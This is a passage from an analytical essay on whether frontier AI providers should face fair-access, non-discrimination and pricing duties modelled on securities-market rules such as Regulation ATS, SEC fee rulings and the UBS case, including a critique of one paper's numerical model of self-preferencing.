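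In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of AT&T complained that Verizon, the local telephone monopoly, had given AT&T poor access to its network. The US Supreme Court ruled for Verizon. It reasoned that forced sharing can weaken both the monopolist's and the rival's incentive to invest, and that it makes judges act as central planners who set prices and terms. The Court added that the essential facilities doctrine has no role where a regulator can already compel access, as telephone regulators could.

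The Court left a narrow exception under which a monopolist could be liable for ending dealings with a rival that had been voluntary and, presumably, profitable. Its example was a 1985 case in which the larger of two ski companies in Aspen ended a joint ticket and then refused to sell the smaller one lift passes even at the retail price. A provider that cut off a long-standing API customer to help its own product would be in a similar position. A provider that withheld a new model from the start would not, because it would have no earlier dealings to end, so a cautious provider has a reason never to start selling its best model.

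European law sets a stricter test on paper. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the only nationwide home-delivery network for newspapers, which belonged to a rival with almost half of the country's circulation. The EU's Court of Justice said that a refusal is unlawful only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks, lacks an objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. The publisher could still use the post or sell through shops, although these options were worse. Showing that its newspaper was too small to pay for its own network was not enough. The publisher had to show that a second network would not be viable even for a newspaper as large as its rival's.

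An AI developer with access to a second-best model would usually fail that test. But the Court relaxed it in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to support an app for finding electric-car chargers. The Court held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant company built its platform for other firms to use, though the company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. An API exists for other firms to use, so this ruling fits AI much better than *Bronner*.

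It still requires dominance. European courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50% and rarely find it below 40%, and American courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of a market. On Besanson's figures, no provider is dominant unless a court defines the market narrowly. European law can treat several firms as collectively dominant, but only if they act as one on the market, which is hard to show for companies that undercut each other every few months.

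### How good the alternatives are

Opponents of a duty think customers can go elsewhere. A Google engineer made an early version of this argument in a leaked memo of May 2023, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real protection against new competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, at least about the most capable models.

Customers do switch suppliers. Besanson reports that Anthropic's share of business API use rose from about 12% in 2023 to 32%, while the share of paying AI users who used Microsoft's Copilot fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Anthropic also cut the price of its Mythos models by two-thirds. A company with captive customers would have less reason to make such a cut, although cheaper computing could explain part of it.

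Open-weight models add to the pressure. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and the lag can differ widely between tasks. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the task that prompted the June export controls, but a company might wait far longer for a free substitute on the hardest security work.

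Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that even good open models solve the problem. Some licences forbid using a model to challenge its owner. Running a model also usually requires renting chips from one of a few cloud companies, which sell AI products of their own. A dominant firm can even give software away to strengthen its position, as Google did with Android. These are fair points about chips and clouds, but they make a weaker case for regulating model providers, because a customer who can rent chips from three companies and run a nearly equal model on them has an alternative.

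Whether an access duty would reduce investment depends on what the duty requires. A provider spends far more on developing models than on serving them, and it must recover that money from sales. A regulator that forced prices down could therefore slow the development of better models. A duty to publish standards would have little effect on sales.

Guaranteed access may also discourage customers from building their own models. Harvey and Cursor might not have begun to train theirs if the law had guaranteed them access to Claude. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that investors avoid start-ups that a dominant platform could crush, and that non-discrimination rules for internet carriers helped online services to grow. That precedent is encouraging, but the carriers owned wires that customers could not easily replace.

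### What losing access has cost

Regulators, technical faults and a government order have each cut people off from AI models without warning, which let economists compare outcomes for those who lost access and those who kept it.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the start of April 2023 until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. Experienced programmers in Italy produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to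 produce anything, and the quality of their work rose. ChatGPT made many programming errors in 2023, and beginners may have lost time to them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the same ban. The two results are hard to reconcile. Some Italians got round the ban by disguising their location, which would make the effect measured in both studies smaller than the true one.

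The ban also affected finance. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Their earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for Italian shares, especially those that few analysts and institutions followed. According to a summary of that paper by the asset manager Mirova, shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI also underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so fear of further bans may explain part of that underperformance.

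Outages of ChatGPT gave researchers a shorter and cleaner test. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that share trading fell during outages, and fell most for companies that had just published news. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the drop on the New York Stock Exchange at roughly 6% across eight major outages between February and August 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) looked at small investors in five-minute intervals and found a similar drop, 5.6% by volume. Traders were evidently already using ChatGPT in 2023. But Cheng told Lee that fears that one outage could shut down the market are unwarranted, because the big institutions use several competing tools.

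The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the only one of these events that involved a recent frontier model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before it went offline with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. It measured the share of each group's pull requests (proposed code changes) that were accepted within seven days, then calculated how much more that share changed in the first group than in the second as Fable 5 went offline and came back.

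Access to Fable 5 raised the rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3), so the true effect could be zero. The developers stayed busy throughout, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. During the suspension, about three-quarters of their requests named Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on a standard coding test. Once Fable 5 returned, only 27% named it, compared with 82% before.

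This result supports only limited conclusions. Authors accepted 95% of the sampled changes themselves, and more than nine in ten were accepted even before the release, which left little room for a better model's value to show. More importantly, Anthropic kept all its other models online, so the developers lost one model but kept their provider, and could continue working in the same tool with the same account.

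The loss of Fable 5 also can't show how much foreclosure harms a company, because everybody lost the model at once, whereas a foreclosed company suffers because its rivals keep what it has lost. The closest evidence is the comparison between Italian and foreign analysts. The foreign analysts kept ChatGPT while covering the same companies, and the Italian analysts fell behind. This is one result about an old model in one profession, but it bears more directly on an access duty than the larger studies of programmers do.

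### Several bottlenecks at once

A supplier can be a bottleneck that customers cannot avoid, even when it has competitors. Every telephone network is the only route to its own subscribers, so European regulators have capped what even small networks charge for incoming calls. American exchanges compete for orders, but each is the only source of its complete order list, so a dealer who wants to see the whole market must buy data from all of them.

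Whether an AI provider is a bottleneck in this sense depends on the customer. A law firm that wants contracts summarised needs only one good model and can choose among several, but a company that sells customers a choice of models needs every popular one. Besanson notes that Microsoft added Claude to its office software in March 2026, alongside OpenAI's models. A smaller competitor that could not offer Claude would lose the users who insist on it, however good its other models were.

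A company can also become dependent on one provider by building a product around a particular model's features. Besanson relies on this local dependence to justify analysing a single provider when the market has three, but concedes that the dependence weakens as companies adopt software that routes requests to whichever model is available. No study has measured the cost of moving a large product from one provider to another. Hua's developers switched within a day, but they stayed with Anthropic.

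Competition helps least when providers impose the same restrictions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do on training rival models and on advanced security work. A company that fails one provider's checks may well fail the other's for the same reason. This can happen even if neither provider has a dominant share and they have not agreed on anything. A threshold low enough to cover both providers would address this problem, which a court looking for a monopolist would miss.

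### A restricted model with no equal

Claude Mythos Preview had no obvious substitute when Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026. General market shares are not useful for assessing the supplier of such a model. The stock-by-stock approach of Regulation ATS would work better because it would treat advanced security work as a separate category, and Anthropic's share of that category was then close to 100%.

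The duty would have come four months late, though, for a security company left out in April. A test of four months in the preceding six would have counted April to July and imposed the duty in August. On 10 August OpenAI announced its own restricted security tier, with a specialised model. Nobody has published a direct comparison with Anthropic's model, but Anthropic may have been the only supplier for just the four months or so that the test would have required. The duty would still have applied after OpenAI's announcement, because a 5% threshold does not require a monopoly. Besanson's restriction score avoids the delay, since a regulator could calculate it on the day of release.

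Besanson would let Anthropic keep the restriction if it published its reasons, admitted everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and set out the conditions for a wider release. The paper concludes that Anthropic had met all three requirements by April, partly because it had admitted competitors such as Google and Microsoft. This conclusion is too generous, because admitting two large rivals does not show that smaller companies with the same need also got access.

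A court would probably not have helped the excluded security companies either. Anthropic had never sold the model generally, so it had no earlier dealings to break off, and the companies could still find flaws with weaker tools. Anthropic also had a serious justification for restricting access, because the model's lead over other models made release riskier as well as making exclusion harmful to competitors.

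For that reason, the lack of an equivalent model is a good reason to require a provider to keep written access standards and records of refusals, but a weak reason to order it to supply the model. Under those requirements, a small security company that Anthropic turned down could have learned why CrowdStrike qualified and it did not, even if the refusal was right.

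## Rules against discrimination between customers

Written standards give customers little protection if a supplier can put anything it likes in them. A provider could adopt a written rule refusing all competitors, apply it consistently and record every refusal. Financial law therefore also limits the distinctions a standard may draw. It lets suppliers treat customers differently if the differences are fair, and most disputes are about which differences are fair.

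### What the financial rules forbid

Under Section 6(b)(5) of the Securities Exchange Act, none of an exchange's rules may be designed to permit "unfair discrimination between customers, issuers, brokers or dealers". Issuers are the companies whose securities trade on the exchange. Two SEC regulations apply the principle to particular services. Rule 603(a), reproduced in Casemine's *Distribution, consolidation, and display of information* (2016), requires an exchange that distributes data on American shares to do so on terms that are "not unreasonably discriminatory". Rule 610(a), set out in eCFR's *Access to quotations*, bars an exchange from imposing unfairly discriminatory terms that hinder anyone from getting efficient access, through a member, to the prices it displays.

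Rule 610(a) therefore protects traders who are not members and have to trade through one. Many users of frontier models are in a similar position because they use a model inside another company's software. A provider can treat its direct customers well and still shut these users out by limiting what the direct customers may pass on, as OpenAI does with Daybreak. A rule that protected only account holders would not cover this.

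Regulation ATS, which requires trading systems above the 5% threshold to provide fair access, also requires them to put their access standards in writing. SEC staff explain that these standards must cover the services a system offers existing subscribers as well as the admission of new ones. For example, a system that reserves a type of order for brokers and dealers must offer it to all of them. Systems must keep records of their current and past standards for at least three years.

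A trading system must also record its reasons for each admission and each refusal, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement* (2024) on the rule's paperwork. The reasons for admissions make it possible to test a refusal, because they show whether the admitted firms met the same standard. Trading systems report to the SEC rather than to the applicant, so the SEC has to make this comparison.

### Who counts as similarly situated

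Lawyers often describe the duty as equal treatment for similarly situated customers, meaning customers alike in every respect that may lawfully affect their terms. On its own, this rule is easy to satisfy because the seller can define the groups. An exchange could give a discount to every firm that trades a billion shares a month and truthfully claim to treat all such firms alike, even if only one firm qualified.

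The SEC's *Staff Guidance on SRO Rule Filings Relating to Fees* (2019) closes this gap in principle. An exchange cannot justify a fee merely by stating that it applies equally to all similarly situated customers. It must show that the distinction between customer groups is meaningful and fair and, if it uses volume tiers, explain why it set them at those levels. The burden of proof is on the exchange, and the SEC can suspend a fee within 60 days of the filing.

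The guidance has no legal force, and exchanges have not always followed it. In *National Securities Exchange Fee Filings*, SIFMA, a trade group for brokers, complained that recent filings for connection fees were short, gave very little justification and repeated the same general statements from one exchange to the next. SIFMA is not neutral, since its members pay those fees, but boilerplate is a predictable result of making a company explain itself on the same form many times a year.

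Many differences in treatment remain lawful. An exchange may, for example, favour customers who have extra duties. In 2025 the SEC approved a plan by the exchange IEX to protect market makers (dealers who must continuously offer to buy and sell) from faster traders who exploit their outdated prices. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued that this was unfair to everyone else, but a federal appeals court rejected its challenge in 2026 (*Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, FindLaw). Only market makers bear the risk of continuous quoting, other investors should gain from the better prices they offer, and IEX's rulebook fixes the formula that triggers the protection.

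The court asked only whether the SEC's reasoning was reasonable, so the ruling does not prove that the plan is the fairest possible. The SEC had earlier rejected a proposal from another exchange, Cboe's EDGA, to delay incoming orders that would trade against quotes already posted there. EDGA's plan also favoured those who post quotes, but Cboe had not shown that this was fair.

Volume, region, cost to serve and risk of misuse would all be meaningful distinctions between AI customers, but being a competitor would not, because it changes none of these. Risk rules that fall mainly on competitors are harder to judge. For example, Anthropic does not yet accept security products that let customers write their own prompts. Such products are harder to police, so the distinction is real, but the rule also keeps out some potential rivals of Claude Security. A regulator that followed the SEC's approach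 would ask Anthropic for evidence of the extra risk and check whether Claude Security meets the same condition.

### A trading system that favoured its owner's product

The bank UBS ran one of the largest private trading systems in the United States. It also sold clients its own trading algorithms, programs that place orders automatically. From March 2010, orders from these algorithms could avoid trading with subscribers that UBS had labelled "non-natural", mostly market makers and high-speed traders. The SEC (2015) found that UBS did not offer this protection to other users and did not tell many of them it existed. When one employee proposed telling a firm about its label, a colleague objected that this "raises too many questions".

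UBS first used subjective criteria to identify the non-natural firms, and later measured how prices moved in the one second after each firm's trades. OpenAI's test for Daybreak, which includes an applicant's ability to strengthen the security "ecosystem", is about as subjective as UBS's original criteria.

In 2011 UBS failed to notice that its system had passed the 5% threshold in as many as four stocks. The SEC found that UBS had broken the fair access rule for those stocks during a five-month period. UBS had no written standard for the feature, denied it to subscribers without objective grounds, and left the denials out of its reports, according to the SEC. UBS settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid about $14.5 million for these and several other violations.

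This is a good precedent for AI, because a provider that kept a model feature for its own coding tool would be doing much the same thing. But the non-discrimination rule achieved little by itself. It covered no more than four stocks at a time, and for the others the SEC relied on UBS's disclosure failures. UBS did not tell all its subscribers about the feature until July 2012. The SEC's order came two and a half years after that, and a developer building on an AI model could lose its market in far less time.

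### Besanson's model of unequal service

A provider that sells both an API and its own applications can gain from serving API customers badly, because some of those customers' users will switch to the provider's application. But some API customers will leave, and the provider will lose their fees. Anthropic spends little on serving an API customer, so losing one costs it most of what that customer paid. OpenAI has less to lose, since by Besanson's figures its API brought in only about a third of its revenue early that year.

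Besanson's model formalizes this trade-off. In the model, a single provider supplies an API to rival applications and runs one of its own. It sets the API price and chooses a quality of service, from 0 to 1, for its own application and for each rival. Quality of service covers speed, reliability, usage limits and features. Rivals then decide whether to enter, invest in their own software and set prices, and consumers choose among the applications. An application's overall quality is a weighted average of the service it receives and its developer's own effort.

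| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Google |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the model | 0.80 |
| m | Provider's margin on its own application | 0.40 |
| S | Market share of the provider's application | none given |
| s | Market share of each rival application | none given, but 20 rivals |
| p | API price | 0.15 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters | 0.5 |
| η | How strongly entry responds to service quality | 0.5 |
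| γ | How fast the cost of quality rises | 1 |
| q | Service quality for rivals | the model determines it |

The provider improves its own service until a further improvement would cost more than it earns. Better service raises the application's quality in proportion to α, which wins customers at the rate S × (1 − S), and each customer is worth m. The cost of a further improvement is γ times the current quality. Since γ is 1, the provider chooses:

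own quality = α × m × S × (1 − S)

Improving a rival's service has two effects on the provider's income. It draws customers away from the provider's application, which costs α × m × S × s. It also attracts API customers, whose extra fees are worth p × ρ × η ÷ q. Setting the net gain equal to the cost of quality gives:

q = (p × ρ × η ÷ q) − (α × m × S × s)

The gap in service is the provider's own quality minus q. It is positive, so that the provider favours itself, only if:

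α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

This is condition (8) in Besanson's paper. The left side is what the provider earns by shifting customers to its own application, and the right side is the API revenue it gives up.

### Checking the numbers

Besanson reports a gap of 0.27 for Google, the largest of any provider. Readers cannot reconstruct such figures from the published values, although Besanson writes that they can. The paper gives no market share for Google's application, so we assume one half, which makes the left side of condition (8) as large as possible. If 20 rivals divide the other half equally, each has a share of 0.025. Google's own quality is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.08.

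For the rivals, p × ρ × η is 0.0375 and α × m × S × s is 0.004. The equation becomes q = 0.0375 ÷ q − 0.004, so q is about 0.19. With Besanson's inputs, Google would give its rivals more than twice the quality it gives itself. Condition (8) fails because its left side is 0.084 and its right side is about 0.196.

No value of q can produce a gap of 0.27, because the formula could not exceed 0.084 even if Google lost no API revenue. This is easy to miss when q is assumed instead of solved for. If rivals got perfect service (q = 1), the right side would shrink to 0.0375 and the condition would appear to hold, but the gap would still be only about 0.05.

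Other plausible inputs do not make Google favour itself in the model either. Besanson considers values of η from 0.2 to 0.8, which put the rivals' quality between 0.12 and 0.24, still above Google's 0.08. The API price would have to fall from 0.15 to below about 0.027 before Google favoured itself. The model also has an optional penalty for serving rivals better than oneself, which Besanson sets to zero. A positive penalty could at most make the two qualities equal.

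The margin of 0.40 also contradicts the model's pricing equation, which implies a margin of at least 1. With that larger margin, a provider would favour itself once it had roughly a quarter of the application market. But under the same equations, a provider with 20 active rivals has a share of only a few percent, so condition (8) fails again.

The company rankings are no better supported. OpenAI's reported gap of 0.20 is about twice the maximum the formula allows with 20 rivals. Besanson attributes the rankings mainly to margins and a score for vertical integration, but the formula does not include that score. Without it, OpenAI would rank above Google at equal market shares because OpenAI's margin is higher. Besanson gives no margin for Anthropic, so readers cannot check its reported gap of 0.02.

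The estimate of harm depends on these gaps. Besanson puts the annual loss from current discrimination at $66 billion, within a range of $35 billion to $95 billion, and describes this as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Besanson calculated it by multiplying numbers of users by a loss per user set by judgement. The paper also miscalculates the loss for Google, since 5 billion users losing $12 each would lose $60 billion, not $45 billion. These calculations are not evidence of whether Google favours its own products.

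The direction of the incentive still holds. With market shares held fixed, the gap widens when the provider's application earns a higher margin or when applications depend more on the model. It narrows when the API earns more or when customers leave more readily. These results follow from the basic trade-off and do not depend on Besanson's numbers.

In a two-period version of the model, the provider serves everybody equally while developers are still deciding whether to build on the API. Once switching has become expensive, it lowers their service to just above the point at which they would leave. Melissa Holyoak, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, described this pattern as "open early, closed late". A regulator who tested a new API and found it fair would therefore have to test it again later.

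Besanson's model omits competition between providers and any fixed limit on computing capacity. Competition should reduce a provider's temptation to discriminate, but a chip shortage could increase it, because the provider could take capacity from a rival and use it for its own product.

### Neutral Inference

In February 2026, Besanson and Marcelo Celani, of the same university, proposed a set of duties called Neutral Inference. The duties would apply only to providers that met conditions much like Besanson's later criteria for designation.

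The central duty is equal service. A provider would give API customers service about as good as its own applications get, after allowing for differences in cost and risk, and would publish standard figures on speed and errors. Besanson's later paper exempts differences caused by preventing abuse, meeting compliance requirements or honouring volume discounts, and adds a duty for restricted models.

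The provider would also keep routing records. An AI assistant that books a trip may choose between its provider's travel service and several run by other companies. The records would list the eligible services, the one the assistant picked and any commercial relationship that affected the choice. Similarly, American brokers publish quarterly reports on where they send customers' orders and what the receiving venues pay them. Besanson would go further and forbid a provider to keep choosing its own service when another is "objectively superior". That would be hard to enforce, since somebody would have to decide which travel service is best.

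Finally, the provider would offer FRAND terms (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) to similarly situated customers, with a fast way to settle disputes. It could still vary its prices, though the difference between subscription and API prices raises separate questions. But it could not charge a customer more for being a rival, impose other terms that handicap rivals, or punish customers for also using another provider. The ban on punishment is a sensible addition because, as condition (8) shows, customers' ability to leave is the main check on a provider, and penalties for trying competitors would weaken that check.

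### Testing for equal service

Besanson and Celani would enforce equal service through regular audits rather than long lawsuits. An auditor would send identical requests through the provider's own application and its API at the same time on the same day. The auditor would compare results separately by customer region, price tier and volume, and would repeat the tests for months so that a brief shortage was not mistaken for a policy.

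In the Besanson and Celani version, the auditor would flag a difference of more than about 15% that lasted over a rolling seven-day window, unless the provider had documented an objective reason. The test would apply to the share of requests refused and to the slowest responses, which auditors usually measure by the time within which 95% or 99% of requests finish. If 95% of requests through the application finished within 8 seconds, the auditor would flag an equivalent API time above 9.2 seconds.

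Sending identical requests to the provider's application and to the API does not guarantee a like-for-like comparison, because the application may add hidden instructions, search for documents, reuse stored answers or call tools that the API lacks. Any developer could build some of these features, but others are privileges of the provider's application. Besanson suggests making the instructions and document search the same on both sides and leaving privileged tools in the comparison. This is reasonable, but the auditor would need the provider's cooperation.

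A provider's own application may also be faster for innocent reasons. It may run in the same data centre as the model, share the model's stored data and send each request through fewer machines. The exemption for cost and risk does not settle how much of that advantage the provider must share. When Google rationed Meta's use of Gemini, an audit might have shown that Meta's requests were failing more often, but only Google's internal records could show whether its own products had faced the same shortage.

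The 15% flag is poorly suited to the harm it is meant to catch, which Besanson and Celani expect to be small, persistent losses of quality that keep rivals "living but not thriving". A provider could serve its rivals 12% more slowly all year without triggering the flag. Lowering the threshold would produce more false alarms, particularly for the slowest 1% of responses, which is only ten responses in a sample of 1,000 requests. Besanson's later paper uses a different threshold, 0.1 on its 0-to-1 quality scale, and doesn't explain how to convert a delay in seconds to that scale.

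Missing features would be easier to catch than slow responses. An auditor could list the tools, input lengths and model versions that the provider's application uses, and check whether an API customer can buy them. The UBS violation was of this kind, and the SEC did not need to measure response times to find it.

Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic treated Claude Code better than rival coding tools, and reports that nobody had published a systematic comparison of first-party and API service by April 2026. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, developers complained that its predecessor had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving computing capacity to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that an ordinary shortage or a change in workloads could have produced the same complaints. A general decline would be discrimination only if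 Anthropic's own products escaped it.

### Contracts that restrict competitors

Discrimination is easier to see in contracts. The bans on using a model's output to train a competing model are worded the same for all customers, but they affect only those who want to compete. An exchange that wanted such a rule would have to show the SEC that any burden on competition was necessary or appropriate to the aims of the Exchange Act, even if the rule was worded the same for everyone.

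The clauses vary in breadth. In 2025 OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using output to develop competing AI models, with exceptions such as internal tools that sort data. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build any competing product or service without its approval. Read literally, Anthropic's clause could cover any coding tool that runs on Claude, since Anthropic sells Claude Code. Anthropic has sold its API to makers of such tools for years, so it evidently does not read the clause that way. But if many good customers may be in breach, the provider can choose whom to enforce the clause against, and a sudden cut-off could ruin a customer.

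The narrower ban, on distillation, has a strong justification and would probably pass the exchange test. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and it can reproduce much of the stronger model's ability for a small fraction of the cost. If customers could do this freely, providers would have less reason to spend billions on development, and the copies might lack the original's safeguards.

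Even this ban restricts customers such as Harvey and Cursor, which have begun training their own models. They generate huge amounts of Claude output that would make excellent training material, but they cannot train on it without Anthropic's permission. A ban on competing products goes much further and would be hard to defend, since it protects the provider's applications rather than its investment in the model.

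### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, prohibits this kind of self-favouring by "gatekeepers", large companies that run services such as search engines, app stores and phone operating systems. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals in search results. If it runs an operating system or a virtual assistant, it must give other firms access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features that its own services use, though it may protect the system's integrity. App stores, search engines and social networks must offer business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

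These duties resemble Neutral Inference, but the Act also bars gatekeepers from using non-public data from their business customers to compete with those customers, a duty that Besanson and Celani leave out. Regulation ATS similarly requires trading systems to keep subscribers' orders from employees who do not need to see them. In the UBS case, the SEC found that 103 such employees had live access to the order book. An AI provider can see how heavily each API customer uses its models, and sometimes what that customer's users ask for. It could use this information to decide which product to copy, even while serving everyone at the same speed.

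The EU's Digital Markets Act, as adopted, has no category for AI models. An API might count as a cloud computing service, in which case the ban on using customers' data would apply. But the duties to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms and to share features do not cover cloud services. Google is already a gatekeeper for search and Android, so the Act can limit how it favours Gemini there, but this does not govern the terms on which Google sells Gemini to developers.

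Experience with Apple suggests that equal access to features takes detailed supervision. In March 2025 the European Commission had to specify how Apple should open nine iPhone connectivity features to makers of other watches and headphones. Apple had already announced in 2024 that it would hold back several new features in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act's requirement to share them. An AI provider under a similar duty could also comply by withholding a feature from everyone.

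## Rules on price and pricing tiers

A provider can treat every customer alike and still shut rivals out by charging more than they can afford. Financial regulators have asked exchanges to show that competition restrains their fees, have tied fees to cost, and in one case have capped them. The results have been poor for market data, and AI adds a difficulty because every request uses scarce computing capacity.

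### Fees that competition should restrain

In 2006 NYSE Arca, an American exchange, proposed to charge for ArcaBook, a data feed it had been giving away. Traders could already see the best price at each exchange, and ArcaBook also showed orders at less attractive prices. For example, a trader with 3,000 shares to sell might see buyers for 1,000 at $10.00 without ArcaBook, and buyers for another 1,000 at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.98 with it. The trader would then know that selling all 3,000 would raise $29,970. The exchange wanted $750 a month from each broker, plus up to $30 for each professional user and $10 for each private investor, with a ceiling of $20,000.

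Under the Securities Exchange Act, exchanges' fees for market data must be "fair and reasonable", which the Act does not define. Opponents of NYSE Arca's data fee wanted the SEC to base it on the cost of service, as regulators do for utilities. The SEC refused, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Order Setting Aside Action by Delegated Authority* (2008), and looked at competition instead. If an exchange faced significant competition, the SEC would approve its fee unless there was a substantial reason not to. An exchange that did not would have to justify its fee another way. The SEC found that NYSE Arca did face significant competition, because it had to attract orders and because traders could manage without its additional data. Only about 5% of the 420,000 professionals who took the basic data bought the exchanges' additional feeds.

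In *NetCoalition v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to US agencies, accepted this test but rejected the SEC's evidence. The SEC had argued both that wide distribution of the data was vital for attracting orders and that most traders did not need it. It had relied on the exchanges' own statements about competition, and it did not know how many users would stop buying if the price rose. The small number of buyers proved little, since those few might have had no alternative. The court also thought cost still mattered, because competition normally pushes a price towards the cost of supplying one more unit, and a price far above that may indicate market power.

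The brokers' victory achieved little. While the case was pending, Congress changed the law so that exchange fees took effect as soon as an exchange filed them. In 2013 the court held that it could not review an SEC decision to leave such a fee in force. The brokers' group SIFMA then tried a procedure for people whose access an exchange has denied or limited. An SEC judge ruled for the exchanges in 2016, partly because SIFMA had not shown that the data was a "need" rather than a "want", according to Markets Media's *SEC Rules for SIFMA in Market Data Case*.

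The SEC's commissioners overturned that ruling in October 2018. They set aside two fees and sent 400 other challenges back to the exchanges, as Jim Hamilton's blog (2018) reported. Sidley's *SEC Issues Landmark Order Rejecting Nasdaq and NYSE Arca Market Data Fee* (2018) explains that the exchanges lost because they failed to prove the fees fair. The commissioners did not find the fees unfair. Two commissioners who joined the decision wrote separately that they did not want the SEC to become a rate setter.

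Less than two years later, the D.C. Circuit threw out the SEC's decision in *The NASDAQ Stock Market, LLC v. SEC* (2020). The court held that the procedure SIFMA had used covers only fees aimed at particular people or firms, and it did not consider whether the fees were reasonable. The SEC accepted in a follow-up order that SIFMA could not use that procedure to challenge them. Fourteen years after NYSE Arca first proposed to charge for ArcaBook, no ruling on whether its fees were fair was still in force.

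A frontier provider would have a better case that competition limits its prices than NYSE Arca, which was the only seller of its own order list. Anthropic has strong competitors and has cut its Mythos prices. But the court wanted to know how many customers would leave if the price rose, which can't be determined by counting competitors. Providers could find this out from their own records of what each type of customer did after earlier price changes. A company that uses a model to summarise documents probably has plenty of choice, but a security firm that wanted the abilities of Mythos Preview in April had very little.

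Providers publish the same token prices for everyone, so a right to complain only about fees aimed at particular customers would not cover most of what they charge.

### Fees based on cost

The closest precedent for AI is a dispute over the price of Nasdaq quotes that began in the early 1980s. Instinet, an electronic trading company, wanted dealers' quotes from Nasdaq to build a service that would compete with Nasdaq's own. The dealers' association that ran Nasdaq proposed to charge $150 a month per subscriber, the same price Nasdaq's own customers paid. The SEC still rejected the fee because it covered the cost of a query function that Instinet was not buying, according to WatersTechnology's *NASD Files Cost-Based Price Plan With Sec; Proposes $50.75 Monthly NQDS Charge*. The SEC then rejected a $79 fee for similar reasons. After a court upheld the cost-based rule in 1986, the association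 proposed $50.75, about a third of its original price.

The SEC said it had based fees strictly on cost in Instinet only because the seller was competing with its customer, and it did not apply the rule to ArcaBook. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with their customers when they sell API access to companies that make coding tools. The Instinet approach would stop them from including the cost of building and marketing their own applications in the API price.

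It would not settle how to divide the costs that several products share. An exchange's trading system produces trades and data together. Suppose the system costs $100 million a year and sending data to customers costs another $5 million. The data costs $5 million to produce if an accountant assigns the whole system to trading, but $55 million if the accountant splits the system equally between trading and data. Neither answer is wrong, because the data would not exist without trading.

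Some exchanges argue that regulators should look only at the combined return from trading and data. They say an exchange that earns more from data has to charge less for trading or lose customers. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on this argument in 2010 because the SEC had not relied on it. The argument is plausible for a broker that buys both products, but lower trading fees do not help a firm that needs the exchange's data and trades elsewhere.

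European rules have run into the same difficulty. Since 2018 MiFIR has required trading venues to sell data on a "reasonable commercial basis", meaning a price based on the cost of producing and distributing the data plus a reasonable margin. Venues had wide freedom in assigning joint costs to data. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) concluded in December 2019 that the rule had not achieved its aim of lowering prices. The EU tied prices more closely to cost in a 2024 amendment and in the technical standards that followed.

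Britain was more cautious. In February 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority finished a study of the markets for benchmarks, credit ratings data and data vendors' services. It found that users might be paying more than they would if competition worked better, but it decided against major intervention, partly because it feared harming the quality and availability of the data.

Defensible cost-based prices for a frontier model vary widely. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, or about 74 cents if all its computing for research and future models is included. Mythos 5.2 is priced at $40 per million output tokens, so at these company-wide averages a cost-based price could be anything from $6 to $30, before salaries and profit. The higher price would charge customers for developing models that do not exist yet, which the lower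 price would not fund at all.

### A maximum price

The SEC capped trading fees without using cost accounting. Most American exchanges charge a fee to the trader who accepts a posted order and pass most of it on, as a rebate, to the trader who posted the order. Since 2005, Rule 610(c) has limited the fee to 30 mils, or $0.003 a share, for stocks priced at $1 or more. The SEC set the cap because its trade-through rule bars an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange displays. This steers traders to whichever exchange has the best price, and without a cap that exchange could charge them any fee.

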